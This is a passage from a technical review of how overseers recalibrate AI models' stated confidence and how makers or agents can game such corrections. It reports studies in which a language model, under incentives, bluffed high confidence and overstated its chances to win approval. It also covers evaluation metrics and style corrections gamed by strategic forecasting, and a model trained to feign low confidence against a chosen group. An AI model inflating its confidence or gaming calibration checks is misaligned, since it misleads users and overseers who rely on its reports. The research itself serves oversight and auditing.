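|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.09461 |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.07573 |
| Combination with one set of weights | 0.07428 |
| Competence gate | 0.07319 |
| XGBoost, a more flexible machine-learning method | 0.07302 |

The gate improved on the recalibrated outside forecast's Brier score by 0.00254, or 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The language models were useful even though the best one alone had a Brier score 25% higher than that forecast's.

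Separate weights account for 0.00109 of the improvement, with an interval of 0.00033 to 0.00186. Tiwari and colleagues had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.001 would be too small to matter in practice, and the interval extends below that threshold. XGBoost's slight lead over the gate was not statistically significant, and the gate has the advantage of weights that anyone can read.

The reference forecast in the second row is the closest thing in this study to a domain-specific recalibration layer. It applies Platt scaling to the outside forecast alone, with a slope and shift for each source that shrink towards general values by the same *n* / (*n* + 50) rule. The 3.35% therefore measures what the language models and the rest of the gate add to such a layer, not the value of recalibrating by source.

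The gain varied greatly between sources.

| Source | Questions | Gain in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 1,037 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| FRED, US economic data | 214 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
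| ACLED, data on armed conflict | 72 | 0.0059 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |

Wikipedia, DBnomics and Yahoo Finance, with 61 to 95 questions each, also had intervals that included zero. The models' combined weight was higher where fewer people had taken part, averaging 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts, although participation doesn't directly measure accuracy.

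In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast before asking for their own. The models became more accurate individually, but the improvement available from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An overseer that makes its own forecast should therefore probably do so before it sees the target's.

### Confirming a small gain takes thousands of events

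Tiwari and colleagues set aside 1,173 later questions, with forecast dates from February 26, 2026 onward. On these questions, the whole method improved the Brier score by 0.00227, close to the original result, but the interval ran from −0.00040 to 0.00494. The questions covered 947 separate events, and they estimate that a reliable test would have needed about 1,800 events. By the same formula, confirming the smaller gain from separate weights would take about 4,100 events.

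Domain-specific correction is also difficult for prediction-market prices. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied markets on whether people would achieve their own goals, which traders tend to price too high. The corrections were based on 11,435 markets that resolved before 2025. On 1,297 later goal markets, a separate correction for such markets lowered the Brier score by 0.0021, with an interval that included zero. A single correction for all markets lowered it by 0.0015, so the separate correction added only 0.0006, even with a known bias and thousands of labels.

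Small samples can also suggest large corrections that may be due to chance. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) mapped calibration for 178 Polymarket markets. Of the 33 priced between 20% and 30%, only 12% resolved "yes", which would suggest reading 25% as 12%. But that gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and it was the largest among ten price bands, so chance could easily explain it.

### What hindcasts leave unproved

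Most of these results come from hindcasts, forecasts that a model makes after the event while researchers try to restrict it to earlier information. The model may still have learned the outcome in training. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's stated knowledge cutoff to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they note that this can't rule out contamination.

Web searches are another source of leaks, because pages change after publication. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got back a price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained such leaks. When they substituted a forecast of 50% for every question with at least five suspected leaks, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. On another of their benchmarks, the open model gpt-oss-120b had seemed to be the best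 forecaster, but 17% of its news queries had leaks, affecting 57% of the questions. Murphy's audit found suspected leaks in only about 1.5% of the results the forecaster saw, but these were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

If a model has picked up hints of the outcome through leaks but still makes cautious forecasts, it will look underconfident, and a recalibration layer fitted to those forecasts will push them towards 0 and 1. In live use, without the hints, the same adjustment would make the forecasts overconfident.

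Questions that take a long time to resolve create a different bias. Suppose the target model gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within a year. If 30 of them do happen, spread evenly over the year, seven or eight will have happened after three months. A question resolves "yes" as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the year is over. An overseer that fitted its correction to the questions resolved by then would have only "yes" outcomes to work from, and would move 30% towards 100% even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

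Using only outcomes available at the time, as the competence gate does, doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, the overseer would have to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. The overseer would then wait a full year for labels on one-year forecasts, and by then a new version may have replaced the target model.

Live tests avoid leaks but favour questions that resolve quickly. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets for a week in August 2025, and 64 of those markets had closed by August 26. The system's Brier score was 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market prices, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few markets. The experiment compared the system with and without search, so it did not test the effect of the correction, Platt scaling.

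## How a corrected model or its maker can respond

The company that makes the target model can read a published correction and adjust the model to cancel it. Suppose the overseer lowers the log-odds of every confidence the model states on legal questions by 0.77, which turns 80% into 65%. If the maker wants users to keep seeing 80%, it can have the model add 0.77 to the log-odds first and report about 90%.

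The answers are no better than before, but users again see 80% confidence. The overseer can undo this by refitting the layer to new outcomes, which show that answers reported at 90% are right 65% of the time. The maker can then raise the model's reported confidence again.

| Stage | Reported confidence | What users see | Share right | Shift after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 80% | 80% | 65% | −0.77 |
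| First response | 90% | 80% | 65% | −1.53 |
| Second response | 95% | 80% | 65% | −2.30 |
| Third response | 98% | 80% | 65% | −3.07 |

Each refit repairs the error completely, but only once enough outcomes are known. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². A small inflation therefore lasts much longer than a large one. By the earlier rule of thumb, it would take about 40 labels to reveal a 15-point inflation in law and about 360 to reveal a 5-point one.

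An honest response makes the published rule just as outdated. If the maker retrains the model to report 65% on the same law answers, the old shift lowers this to 46%, which is 19 points too low. Until the overseer refits the rule, a maker that fixes its model's overconfidence looks worse than one that does not.

Credit scoring has the same difficulty. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) analyses lenders whose borrowers can alter, at a cost, a number used to score them. If a lender fits its model to data from before borrowers had a reason to manipulate that number, the correct intercept, slope or both later shift down, unless the number had no predictive value to begin with.

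### What refitting cannot recover

After a uniform shift, answers with different chances of being right still get different reports, so a new map can restore the original numbers. This fails when the model gives those answers the same report. Suppose half of a model's law answers have an 80% chance of being right and the other half 50%, and the model can tell which are which. Honest reports would give a Brier score of 0.205. If the model instead reports 90% for all of them, the best the overseer can do is read 90% as 65%. The result is perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score worsens to 0.2275, and someone who double-checks every answer below 70% must check all of them instead of half.

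*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the term "refinement error" for the error that remains after the best possible correction. *CalArena* (2026) notes that a bad correction can increase this error.

If the model has to answer in whole percentages, even the escalation in the table eventually leads it to report different levels of confidence as the same number. By the sixth response, answers it would originally have put at 80% and at 90% both round to 100%.

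#### Why a pass mark merges reports

Lovén and Tarkoma studied an AI agent that gains from its report in two ways. A scoring rule pays it for accuracy, and a high report may earn it permission to act. With the Brier score, an agent whose true chance of success is *p* chooses the report *r* that maximises

−β(*r* − *p*)² + γ*q*(*r*),

where *q*(*r*) is the probability of approval, γ is the value of approval to the agent, and β is the weight on accuracy.

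If the probability of approval rises linearly with the report, every agent inflates its report by the same amount, except those near the ends of the scale. With *q*(*r*) = *r* and γ/β = 0.09, that amount is 4.5 points. Subtracting a single published constant then restores calibration for these agents.

But an overseer usually wants to approve some actions and reject others. In Lovén and Tarkoma's main example, an action is worth approving if its chance of success is at least 40%, and γ/β is again 0.09. Since 0.09 is 0.3², an agent will overstate its chances by up to 30 points to gain approval. With a pass mark of 40%, the overseer would therefore approve actions with only a 10% chance of success. With a pass mark of 70%, the overseer approves exactly the actions worth approving, because 40% is the lowest chance that an agent will report as 70%.

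Every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% then reports 70%. If those chances are equally common, refitting would correct 70% to 55%, and no correction could distinguish an agent with a 41% chance from one with a 69% chance. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every approval rule that sorts agents perfectly makes some agents with different chances give the same report, provided that approval isn't valuable enough to make even the largest exaggeration worthwhile. Their proof covers all strictly proper scores, meaning those under which honesty gives the best expected score when nothing else is at stake.

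The merging does not harm the approver, because its decisions are all correct, but it does harm anyone else who needs the probability itself, such as an insurer deciding how much to charge. To set the right pass mark, the approver must also know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. An overseer of a language model would have to estimate this from the model's behaviour.

In a related model of a platform that sends forecasts to a customer, Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, found that when the penalty for miscalibration is small, the platform's forecasts are further from the truth and the customer responds less to them.

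### The Confidence Game

Many AI systems earn money when people use them, whether or not they succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, modelled this case and then tested it on a language model. The game has two rounds, each with a new task:

1. The agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low. In the experiments these chances are 85% and 15%.
2. It reports "high" or "low" to the user.
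3. The user either does the task herself, for a certain net gain of 0.50, or pays the agent a fee of 0.10 for a chance to gain 1.00. Delegating pays only if the chance of success is above 60%.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If not, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

The agent may be honest or strategic, and it may be more or less able. A more able agent has a high chance of success on more of its tasks. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she updates her beliefs about both. A strategic agent cares only about its fees over the two rounds.

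Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report. A strategic agent would then stop being honest, because a false high report would earn the fee without harming its reputation. How often it bluffs depends on how much it values the second fee and how well its reputation would survive a failure. The agent can also gain by reporting "low" on an easy task, but only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

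#### What a language model did

In the first experiment, the researchers told the open model gpt-oss-120b its true chance of success on each task, so any distortion came from the incentives, not poor self-knowledge. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round. The model reported "high" on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent should always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate.

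The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and that its reports need not match the truth, so the experiment measures how the model responds to an explicit incentive, not how often models bluff in ordinary use. Other wordings of the prompt, with the same payoffs, raised the rate of bluffing to as much as 86%.

The second experiment used 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions and a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The model had to judge its own chances and answered each question both with and without the game. The table covers 1,088 such pairs of answers.

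| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy at confidence of 0.90 or above | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The incentive doubled overconfidence, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. Most of that drop remained across three variations of the prompt.

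The halved gap between right and wrong answers suggests that the reports became less informative, though compressing the scale alone would also narrow it. The last row is stronger evidence. When the model was asked plainly, its most confident answers were 14 points more accurate than its average answer, compared with less than 8 points in the game. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and a recalibration layer that receives only the report must give all of those answers the same corrected confidence.

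#### How much a correction could save

From the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so it would also affect an ideal user, who knows exactly how the agent reports and has correct beliefs about what kinds of agents exist. Better interpretation could recover the other 29%.

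No user in the study applies a fitted recalibration layer. The users are mathematical idealisations, and the second experiment, on mathematics questions, had no user. But a calculation shows what such a layer could do with the measured reports. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, half are hard, and all agents report as gpt-oss-120b did. They then give high reports on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, and they succeed on 60% of the tasks with high reports. A well-fitted layer would convert "85%" to 60%. That is correct, but at 60% delegating is no better than doing the task oneself, so the corrected report is almost useless to the user.

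A user who knows the agents' reporting rule but misjudges their ability can do worse on average than one who takes reports at face value. This happens when all agents are strategic and more than 73% of them are able, because the user who knows the rule becomes too sceptical. An overseer that corrects for bluffing therefore also needs up-to-date evidence about how often the model succeeds.

### Gaming the calibration score

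Makers may also respond to the score the overseer uses to judge them. If a public ranking rewards low ECE, the easiest way to do well is to have the model give every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, like the example model that reports 80% on every question in law and geography.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an extreme case in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. The true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE puts each distinct forecast in its own bin. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so each bin holds a single event. Its outcome is 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the forecast, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero. Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under all the calibration measures known before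 theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

#### The three-block coin example

A forecaster who sees results as they arrive has another option. For example, there might be 300 events in three blocks of 100. The events in the first block are fair coin flips, those in the second never happen, and those in the third always do. The forecaster knows this in advance, so honest forecasts are 50%, then 0%, then 100%.

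Suppose 55 of the coin flips come up heads. The forecasts of 50% are then off by 5 points, and the ECE is 100/300 × 0.05 = 0.017. The forecaster can remove even this error by forecasting 50% for ten of the events in the second block, which are certain not to happen. There are now 110 forecasts of 50%, and exactly 55 of those events happened.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.017 | 0.083 |
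| Strategic | 0 | 0.092 |

The strategic forecaster has a perfect calibration score after giving ten forecasts it knew to be wrong. Its Brier score gets worse, as it should. The Brier score is truthful, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, but it doesn't isolate calibration. An honest forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25 no matter how many flips there are, while a calibration measure should approach zero as the number of flips grows.

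#### The search for a truthful measure

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They used a version of the coin example with many short blocks to show that forecasters could game all the existing calibration measures. They proposed scoring a random subset of the forecasts, in which each forecast has an even chance of being included. The forecaster then doesn't know which past errors will count, so cancelling them helps much less. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable, so a forecaster may still gain from gaming, but only by a limited amount.

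In August 2025, Hartline and colleagues found a perfectly truthful measure for batches, where the forecaster commits to every number before seeing any outcome. This is the usual situation when a model answers a test. Their averaged two-bin error works as follows:

1. Pick a cutoff between 0 and 1 at random, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
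3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average over all possible cutoffs.

It is truthful because honest forecasts minimize its expected value. For independent events, the expected square in a bin is the square of the forecaster's total bias there, plus the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its events, where *p* is the true probability. Summed over all bins, the second part is the same however the forecasts divide the events, so only the bias depends on the forecasts, and it is zero when they are honest. ECE lacks this property because putting more events into one bin averages out the noise and lowers the score.

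A truthful calibration measure still gives a model little reason to be informative. For 1,000 questions drawn at random from law and geography in equal proportions, a model that reports 80% every time has an expected two-bin error of 0.000160, while a model that reports the true rates of 65% and 95% has an expected error of 0.000138. The difference favors honest reporting, but it is too small to notice in practice and shrinks as the test grows. An overseer that wants to discourage merged reports should therefore also reward a low Brier score.

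#### Forecasts made in sequence

No calibration measure for sequential forecasts, where earlier outcomes are known, can be perfectly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones as the number of forecasts grows. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026).

A simple example shows how a calibration measure can reward dishonest forecasts. A forecaster predicts ten fair coin flips, then ten events that are certain to happen. Once in 1,024 times, all ten flips come up tails. An honest forecaster, who gave heads a 50% chance each time, then looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events, exactly half of the events given 50% will have happened. Any measure that ignores the order of events and scores the two records differently must give the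 dishonest one the better score. A forecaster who lies only in this rare case therefore does better on average than an honest one. Gokul and colleagues extend the proof to measures that account for order.

However, the reward for lying can be tiny. The same paper constructs measures under which the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as forecasts accumulate. The method takes an existing calibration measure, counts only the amount above an allowance for chance, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. With 10,000 forecasts, one setting that the proof permits would ignore any calibration error below 0.1, so an overseer would have to give up detecting some small biases in order to discourage small lies.

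These measures remove only incentives that the score creates, so they would not reward honesty in the Confidence Game, where the agent earns its fee by being chosen.

### Correcting a judge's taste for long answers

The best-documented case of a public correction aimed at gaming concerns length rather than subject. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers their answers to those of a baseline model on 805 instructions. The judge favours long answers, so makers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, published a correction based on the formula

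log-odds of a win = model quality + φ · tanh(difference in length) + effect of the instruction,

where the difference in length is divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length matters for that model. The function tanh flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

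To measure the effect on gaming, they asked the same models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Each cell gives the original win rate, then the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

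Across the models tested, the relative variation caused by these prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Claude 2.1 could still gain 5 points by giving more detail, so the correction did not remove the incentive completely. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence for this increase was borderline (*p* = 0.07).

The correction also created a new way to game the measure. Dubois and colleagues altered a set of GPT-4 answers to exploit it. The altered answers won 3.7% of the time under the original measure but 25.9% under a simple version of the correction. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure. Anyone who publishes a correction should therefore test how it can be gamed, as well as whether it reduces the old bias.

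The formula is fitted without human judgments, so it can't distinguish a judge's bias from a real advantage of longer answers, and it removes both. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* addresses this by separating the amount of information in an answer from qualities unrelated to length, such as correctness, and proposes a different adjustment, AdapAlpaca.

#### What came after it

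Later public rankings applied the same idea to human votes and to more features. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into rankings. Newer models then seemed more emotionally expressive, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and how long a response takes to load.

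The list of corrected features has grown as models have changed, much like the shifts in the law table. This doesn't show that makers changed their models because of the corrections, since people may just like expressive answers. The overseer can refit a shift in log-odds automatically, but someone has to notice a new feature before anyone can correct for it.

Makers can also respond by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on Chatbot Arena and published only some of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. A correction for style would not remove this error, because it comes from the company's choice of score rather than from the answers.

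## Publishing the corrections and having them checked

A published correction may be wrong from the start or become wrong when the maker changes the target model. Outsiders can detect either problem only if the overseer publishes its evidence along with the correction. Fiedler's checklist for AI judges addresses some of the same issues. Some corrections are short enough to read, for example the competence gate's weights.

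A full entry for the law example could look like this. The model, classifier and date are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target model | Model M, version 3.1 |
| Output corrected | Stated confidence in its own answers |
| Domain | Questions that classifier C, version 2, labels as law |
| Map | Read 80% as 65%; no rule for other levels |
| Labels | 500 answers to randomly chosen law questions, graded against an answer key |
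| Accuracy at 80% | 65% (95% interval 61% to 69%) |
| Brier score on these answers | 0.2500 before, 0.2275 after |
| AUROC within law | 0.5 before and after |
| Domains examined | 20 |
| Date of the answers | October 2026 |
| Suspend if | The maker releases a new version, or the model stops stating 80% on law questions |
| Withdraw if | More than 72 of 100 new law answers at 80% are right |

The map covers only 80% because the law data can't settle what 90% should become.

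Knowing how many domains the overseer examined helps readers judge whether the gap could be a false alarm. Here the gap is about seven standard errors, so it would be convincing even if the overseer had examined a thousand domains.

The Brier score after correction is slightly too low because it is calculated on the same answers used to fit the rule. By the earlier formula, fitting a rule to 500 labels adds about 0.0005 on average, so the expected score on new answers is 0.228.

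Publishing the 500 graded answers would let anyone recompute the 65%. But the maker could then train the model on those questions, so later checks need new ones.

### When a correction goes out of date

The withdrawal limit is 72.5% accuracy, halfway between the model's stated 80% and the corrected 65%. If the model becomes right on more than 72.5% of these answers, 80% is closer to its true accuracy and the correction does more harm than good. At any lower accuracy the correction still helps, although the overseer should fit a larger one if accuracy falls to 50%.

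A check on 100 new answers is fairly reliable for large changes. If accuracy is still 65%, more than 72 answers will be right only about 6% of the time. That will happen about 97% of the time if accuracy has risen to 80%, and about 72% of the time if it has risen to 75%.

Labels may arrive slowly, though. An overseer that gets ten graded law answers a week needs ten weeks for this check, and the maker may release another version before then. Suspending the rule at each new version is therefore safer than waiting for evidence that it has failed.

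The overseer can detect some changes without labels. If the maker cancels the rule by having the model report 90% instead of 80% on law questions, the overseer will see that the model no longer answers them with 80%.

A correction can remain useful after some changes. Landesberg and Narayan's correction for a judge's grades still worked for a larger model but failed for a system instructed to mislead users. They changed the system being graded, not the judge, so their results don't show how long a correction lasts when the target model changes. That probably varies by model and by domain. Overseers could measure it by keeping withdrawn entries on record, with the date and reason for each withdrawal.

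### Describing weaknesses in plain language

An overseer also has to find the domains and describe them in words. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, automated this for weaknesses, meaning abilities on which a model scores badly. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model describes the ability that each question in a benchmark requires.
2. A clustering program groups similar descriptions, then splits each group again and again, which produces a tree running from the whole benchmark down to single questions.
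3. A language model names each branch by summarising the descriptions below it.
4. A statistical test checks whether the target's accuracy on a branch is significantly below a chosen threshold.
5. The method reports the branch as a weakness if all its sufficiently large sub-branches also fall significantly below the threshold. Otherwise, it looks further down the tree.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

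#### Whether the descriptions hold on new questions

Zeng and colleagues sorted new questions from four benchmarks into the existing trees. Accuracy on questions placed in weak branches was generally below the threshold, and a stricter threshold generally picked out branches with even lower accuracy. Results were similar when they applied the MATH tree to a set of college mathematics questions, and a tree built from real user conversations to two other collections of conversations.

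These tests sorted the questions by their embeddings, so they support the clusters but don't test the written descriptions. To test the descriptions, another experiment had a language model read each one and pick out the new questions it applied to. The target models did worse on questions picked using EvalTree's descriptions than on those picked using descriptions from two earlier methods. EvalTree's descriptions also usually matched the true weaknesses better in simulated results with ten planted weaknesses. This makes EvalTree the best of the three methods, but a reader still can't assume that a model will answer 49% of new trigonometry questions correctly.

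One reason for caution is that the method tests many branches without correcting for the false alarms this produces. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for these when they choose the threshold.

A reported weakness can also come from bad labels. On Chatbot Arena, EvalTree found a branch about communication on sensitive subjects where GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models, such as Alpaca 13B. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. An overseer that used these votes as labels would have published a correction for a fault GPT-4 didn't have, so an entry should give the source of its labels.

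#### From weaknesses to calibration errors

A model can be weak in a subject and still be well calibrated in it. If it gets 49% of trigonometry questions right and its stated confidence is 49%, it needs no correction. If the same model gets 75% of counting questions right and its stated confidence is 95%, it is 20 points overconfident in counting, even though it is better at counting than at trigonometry.

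To find domains for recalibration, step 4 would have to compare accuracy with mean stated confidence instead of a fixed threshold. Step 5 would then help find errors that a broad domain hides. In the earlier example, where the model is right on 80% of contract questions but only 50% of tax questions, the method would report tax instead of law, with the rule "read 80% as 50%". If the 500 law answers are split evenly between the two subjects, this rule lowers the Brier score over all 500 by 0.045, twice as much as the rule for law does.

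### How many labels an audit needs

An auditor who can query the target model can check the law entry directly by asking new questions, keeping those that the classifier labels as law, and counting the correct answers. By the earlier calculation, 80 graded answers would be enough to detect a 15-point bias four times out of five.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows how many labels it takes to answer a broader question, whether the confidence users see still contains any error that would matter to their decisions.

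If a ticket pays $1 when a law answer is right and is priced at 70 cents, a reader who trusts the stated 80% buys it and loses 5 cents on average. A reader who corrects the 80% to 65% sells it and gains 5 cents on average, so the correction is worth 10 cents. At a price just under 80 cents, the correction is worth about 30 cents, the most it can be worth at any price.

The general measure, called calibration decision loss, is the most that any user could gain by reinterpreting the stated confidence:

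loss = max over ℓ and κ of E[ℓ(*p*, *y*) − ℓ(κ(*p*), *y*)].

Here *p* is the stated confidence, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and κ is a rule for reinterpreting *p*, chosen from a permitted family. The user's penalty, ℓ, can be any bounded function under which honest probabilities do best. The loss is never more than twice the ECE, and in the law example it is exactly twice (0.30 against an ECE of 0.15).

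#### Testing and auditing

A tester and an auditor both examine labelled answers and must give the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time. They differ in which models they have to accept.

| | Must reject if | Must accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Loss is above α | Loss is at most β |
| Auditor | Loss is above α | ECE is at most β/2 |

Auditing is never harder than testing, because any model that an auditor must accept has a loss of at most β, and a tester must accept every such model.

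For example, suppose a model states confidences between 49% and 51% to many decimal places, and is right exactly when the last digit is even. If each distinct number has its own bin, the ECE is about 50 points. But an increasing rule, which always maps higher confidence to higher confidence, can't separate odd digits from even ones, so it gains almost nothing. If only increasing rules are allowed, a tester should accept this model, but an auditor may reject it.

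#### The bound

More flexible rules require more labels. The VC dimension, *d*, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of confidence levels at which the permitted rules allow every combination of buying and selling. For increasing rules, *d* is 1, because a reader who buys at 60% must also buy at 80%.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a tester needs at most *d*/ε² labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ε = α − β is the gap between the loss it must reject and the loss it may have to accept. The table applies this bound to several families of rules.

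| Permitted rules | *d* | Labels sufficient for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing rules, including isotonic maps and Platt maps with a positive slope | 1 | About 1/ε² |
| Rules that buy in up to five separate bands of confidence | 10 | About 10/ε² |
| Any rule, with confidence in whole percentages | 101 | About 101/ε² |
| Any smooth rule on a continuous scale | Unlimited | No finite number |

These are rates of growth, not label counts. Allowing five bands instead of increasing rules multiplies the number of labels needed by about ten, and halving ε multiplies it by four. Any auditor needs at least about √*d* labels, even just to tell a perfectly calibrated model from one with a loss above 1/8.

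The last row shows that smooth rules, which never move two confidences further apart, allow every combination of buying and selling for any number of confidence levels. A smooth rule can move every confidence close to 50%, leaving some slightly above it and others slightly below. At a price of 50 cents, these small differences determine whether the reader buys or sells.

If the overseer uses only increasing rules, it needs to publish just one map per domain, not one for each use. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with enough labels, a single isotonic map serves every user nearly as well as the best increasing rule for that user's decision.

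### Finding errors that nobody has listed

An auditor may also want to know whether the overseer has missed any domains. One way to check is to give each answer a weight *w* between −1 and 1 and average *w* × (*y* − *p*). If the model is calibrated, this average is zero for any weights that depend only on its stated confidence. If it is calibrated within every domain, the average is still zero when the weights also depend on the domain.

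In the pooled law and geography answers, giving every answer a weight of 1 produces an average of zero because the two errors cancel. Weights of −1 for law and 1 for geography produce 0.15. Finding the right weights is hard, but anyone can then verify the result on new labels by calculating a single average.

Finding useful weights amounts to predicting the model's errors, since the weights should be positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. For groups of inputs, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already linked this problem to agnostic learning, or learning from noisy labels. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved a similar result for models that assign probabilities to several possible answers, with weights that depend on those probabilities. An efficient method for finding the weights yields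 an efficient method for agnostic learning, and vice versa.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to 20 illnesses, and a doctor adds up the probabilities of the infections and treats the patient if the total exceeds 70%. Other doctors may care about any of over a million other sets of illnesses. The totals may be miscalibrated even if each illness's probability is calibrated. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum showed that checking every set at every cutoff is as hard as agnostically learning halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a cutoff. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the running time of any method for checking them all must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of illnesses.

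The problem is easier if the weights change gradually around the cutoff instead of jumping. For *k* possible answers and a tolerance of α, the running time is then at most about *k* raised to a constant multiple of 1/α. That is manageable when the tolerance is loose, but halving the tolerance squares the bound.

An overseer can publish a calibration error with evidence that is easy to check, but it usually can't prove that no others remain. Searching for more errors and finding none is weak evidence of good calibration. Passing Afrin and Shihab's transfer certificate is similarly weak evidence, because the certificate rejected few of the maps that were badly wrong.

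### Checking a model without seeing it

A maker that refuses to let an auditor inspect its model may have something to hide. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can train a model to report falsely low confidence on chosen inputs while leaving its answers almost unchanged. A lender could use this against a group of applicants by sending them to a slow manual review on the grounds that the model was uncertain. An accuracy audit would miss this, but a calibration audit could detect it because the model would be underconfident on that group.

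Their audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else:

1. The provider commits to a model, which prevents it from substituting another one during the audit.
2. For each case in a reference set, the provider proves that the committed model produced the stated confidence.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into confidence bins and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin.
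4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a public threshold.

Rabanser and colleagues tested small classifiers, not language models. In each test, they retrained the classifier to be unsure about one group of inputs. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

| Data | Share of inputs affected | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per case |
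|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.03 seconds |
| Everyday images | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | Under 333 seconds |
| Ages from faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds |
| Loans | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
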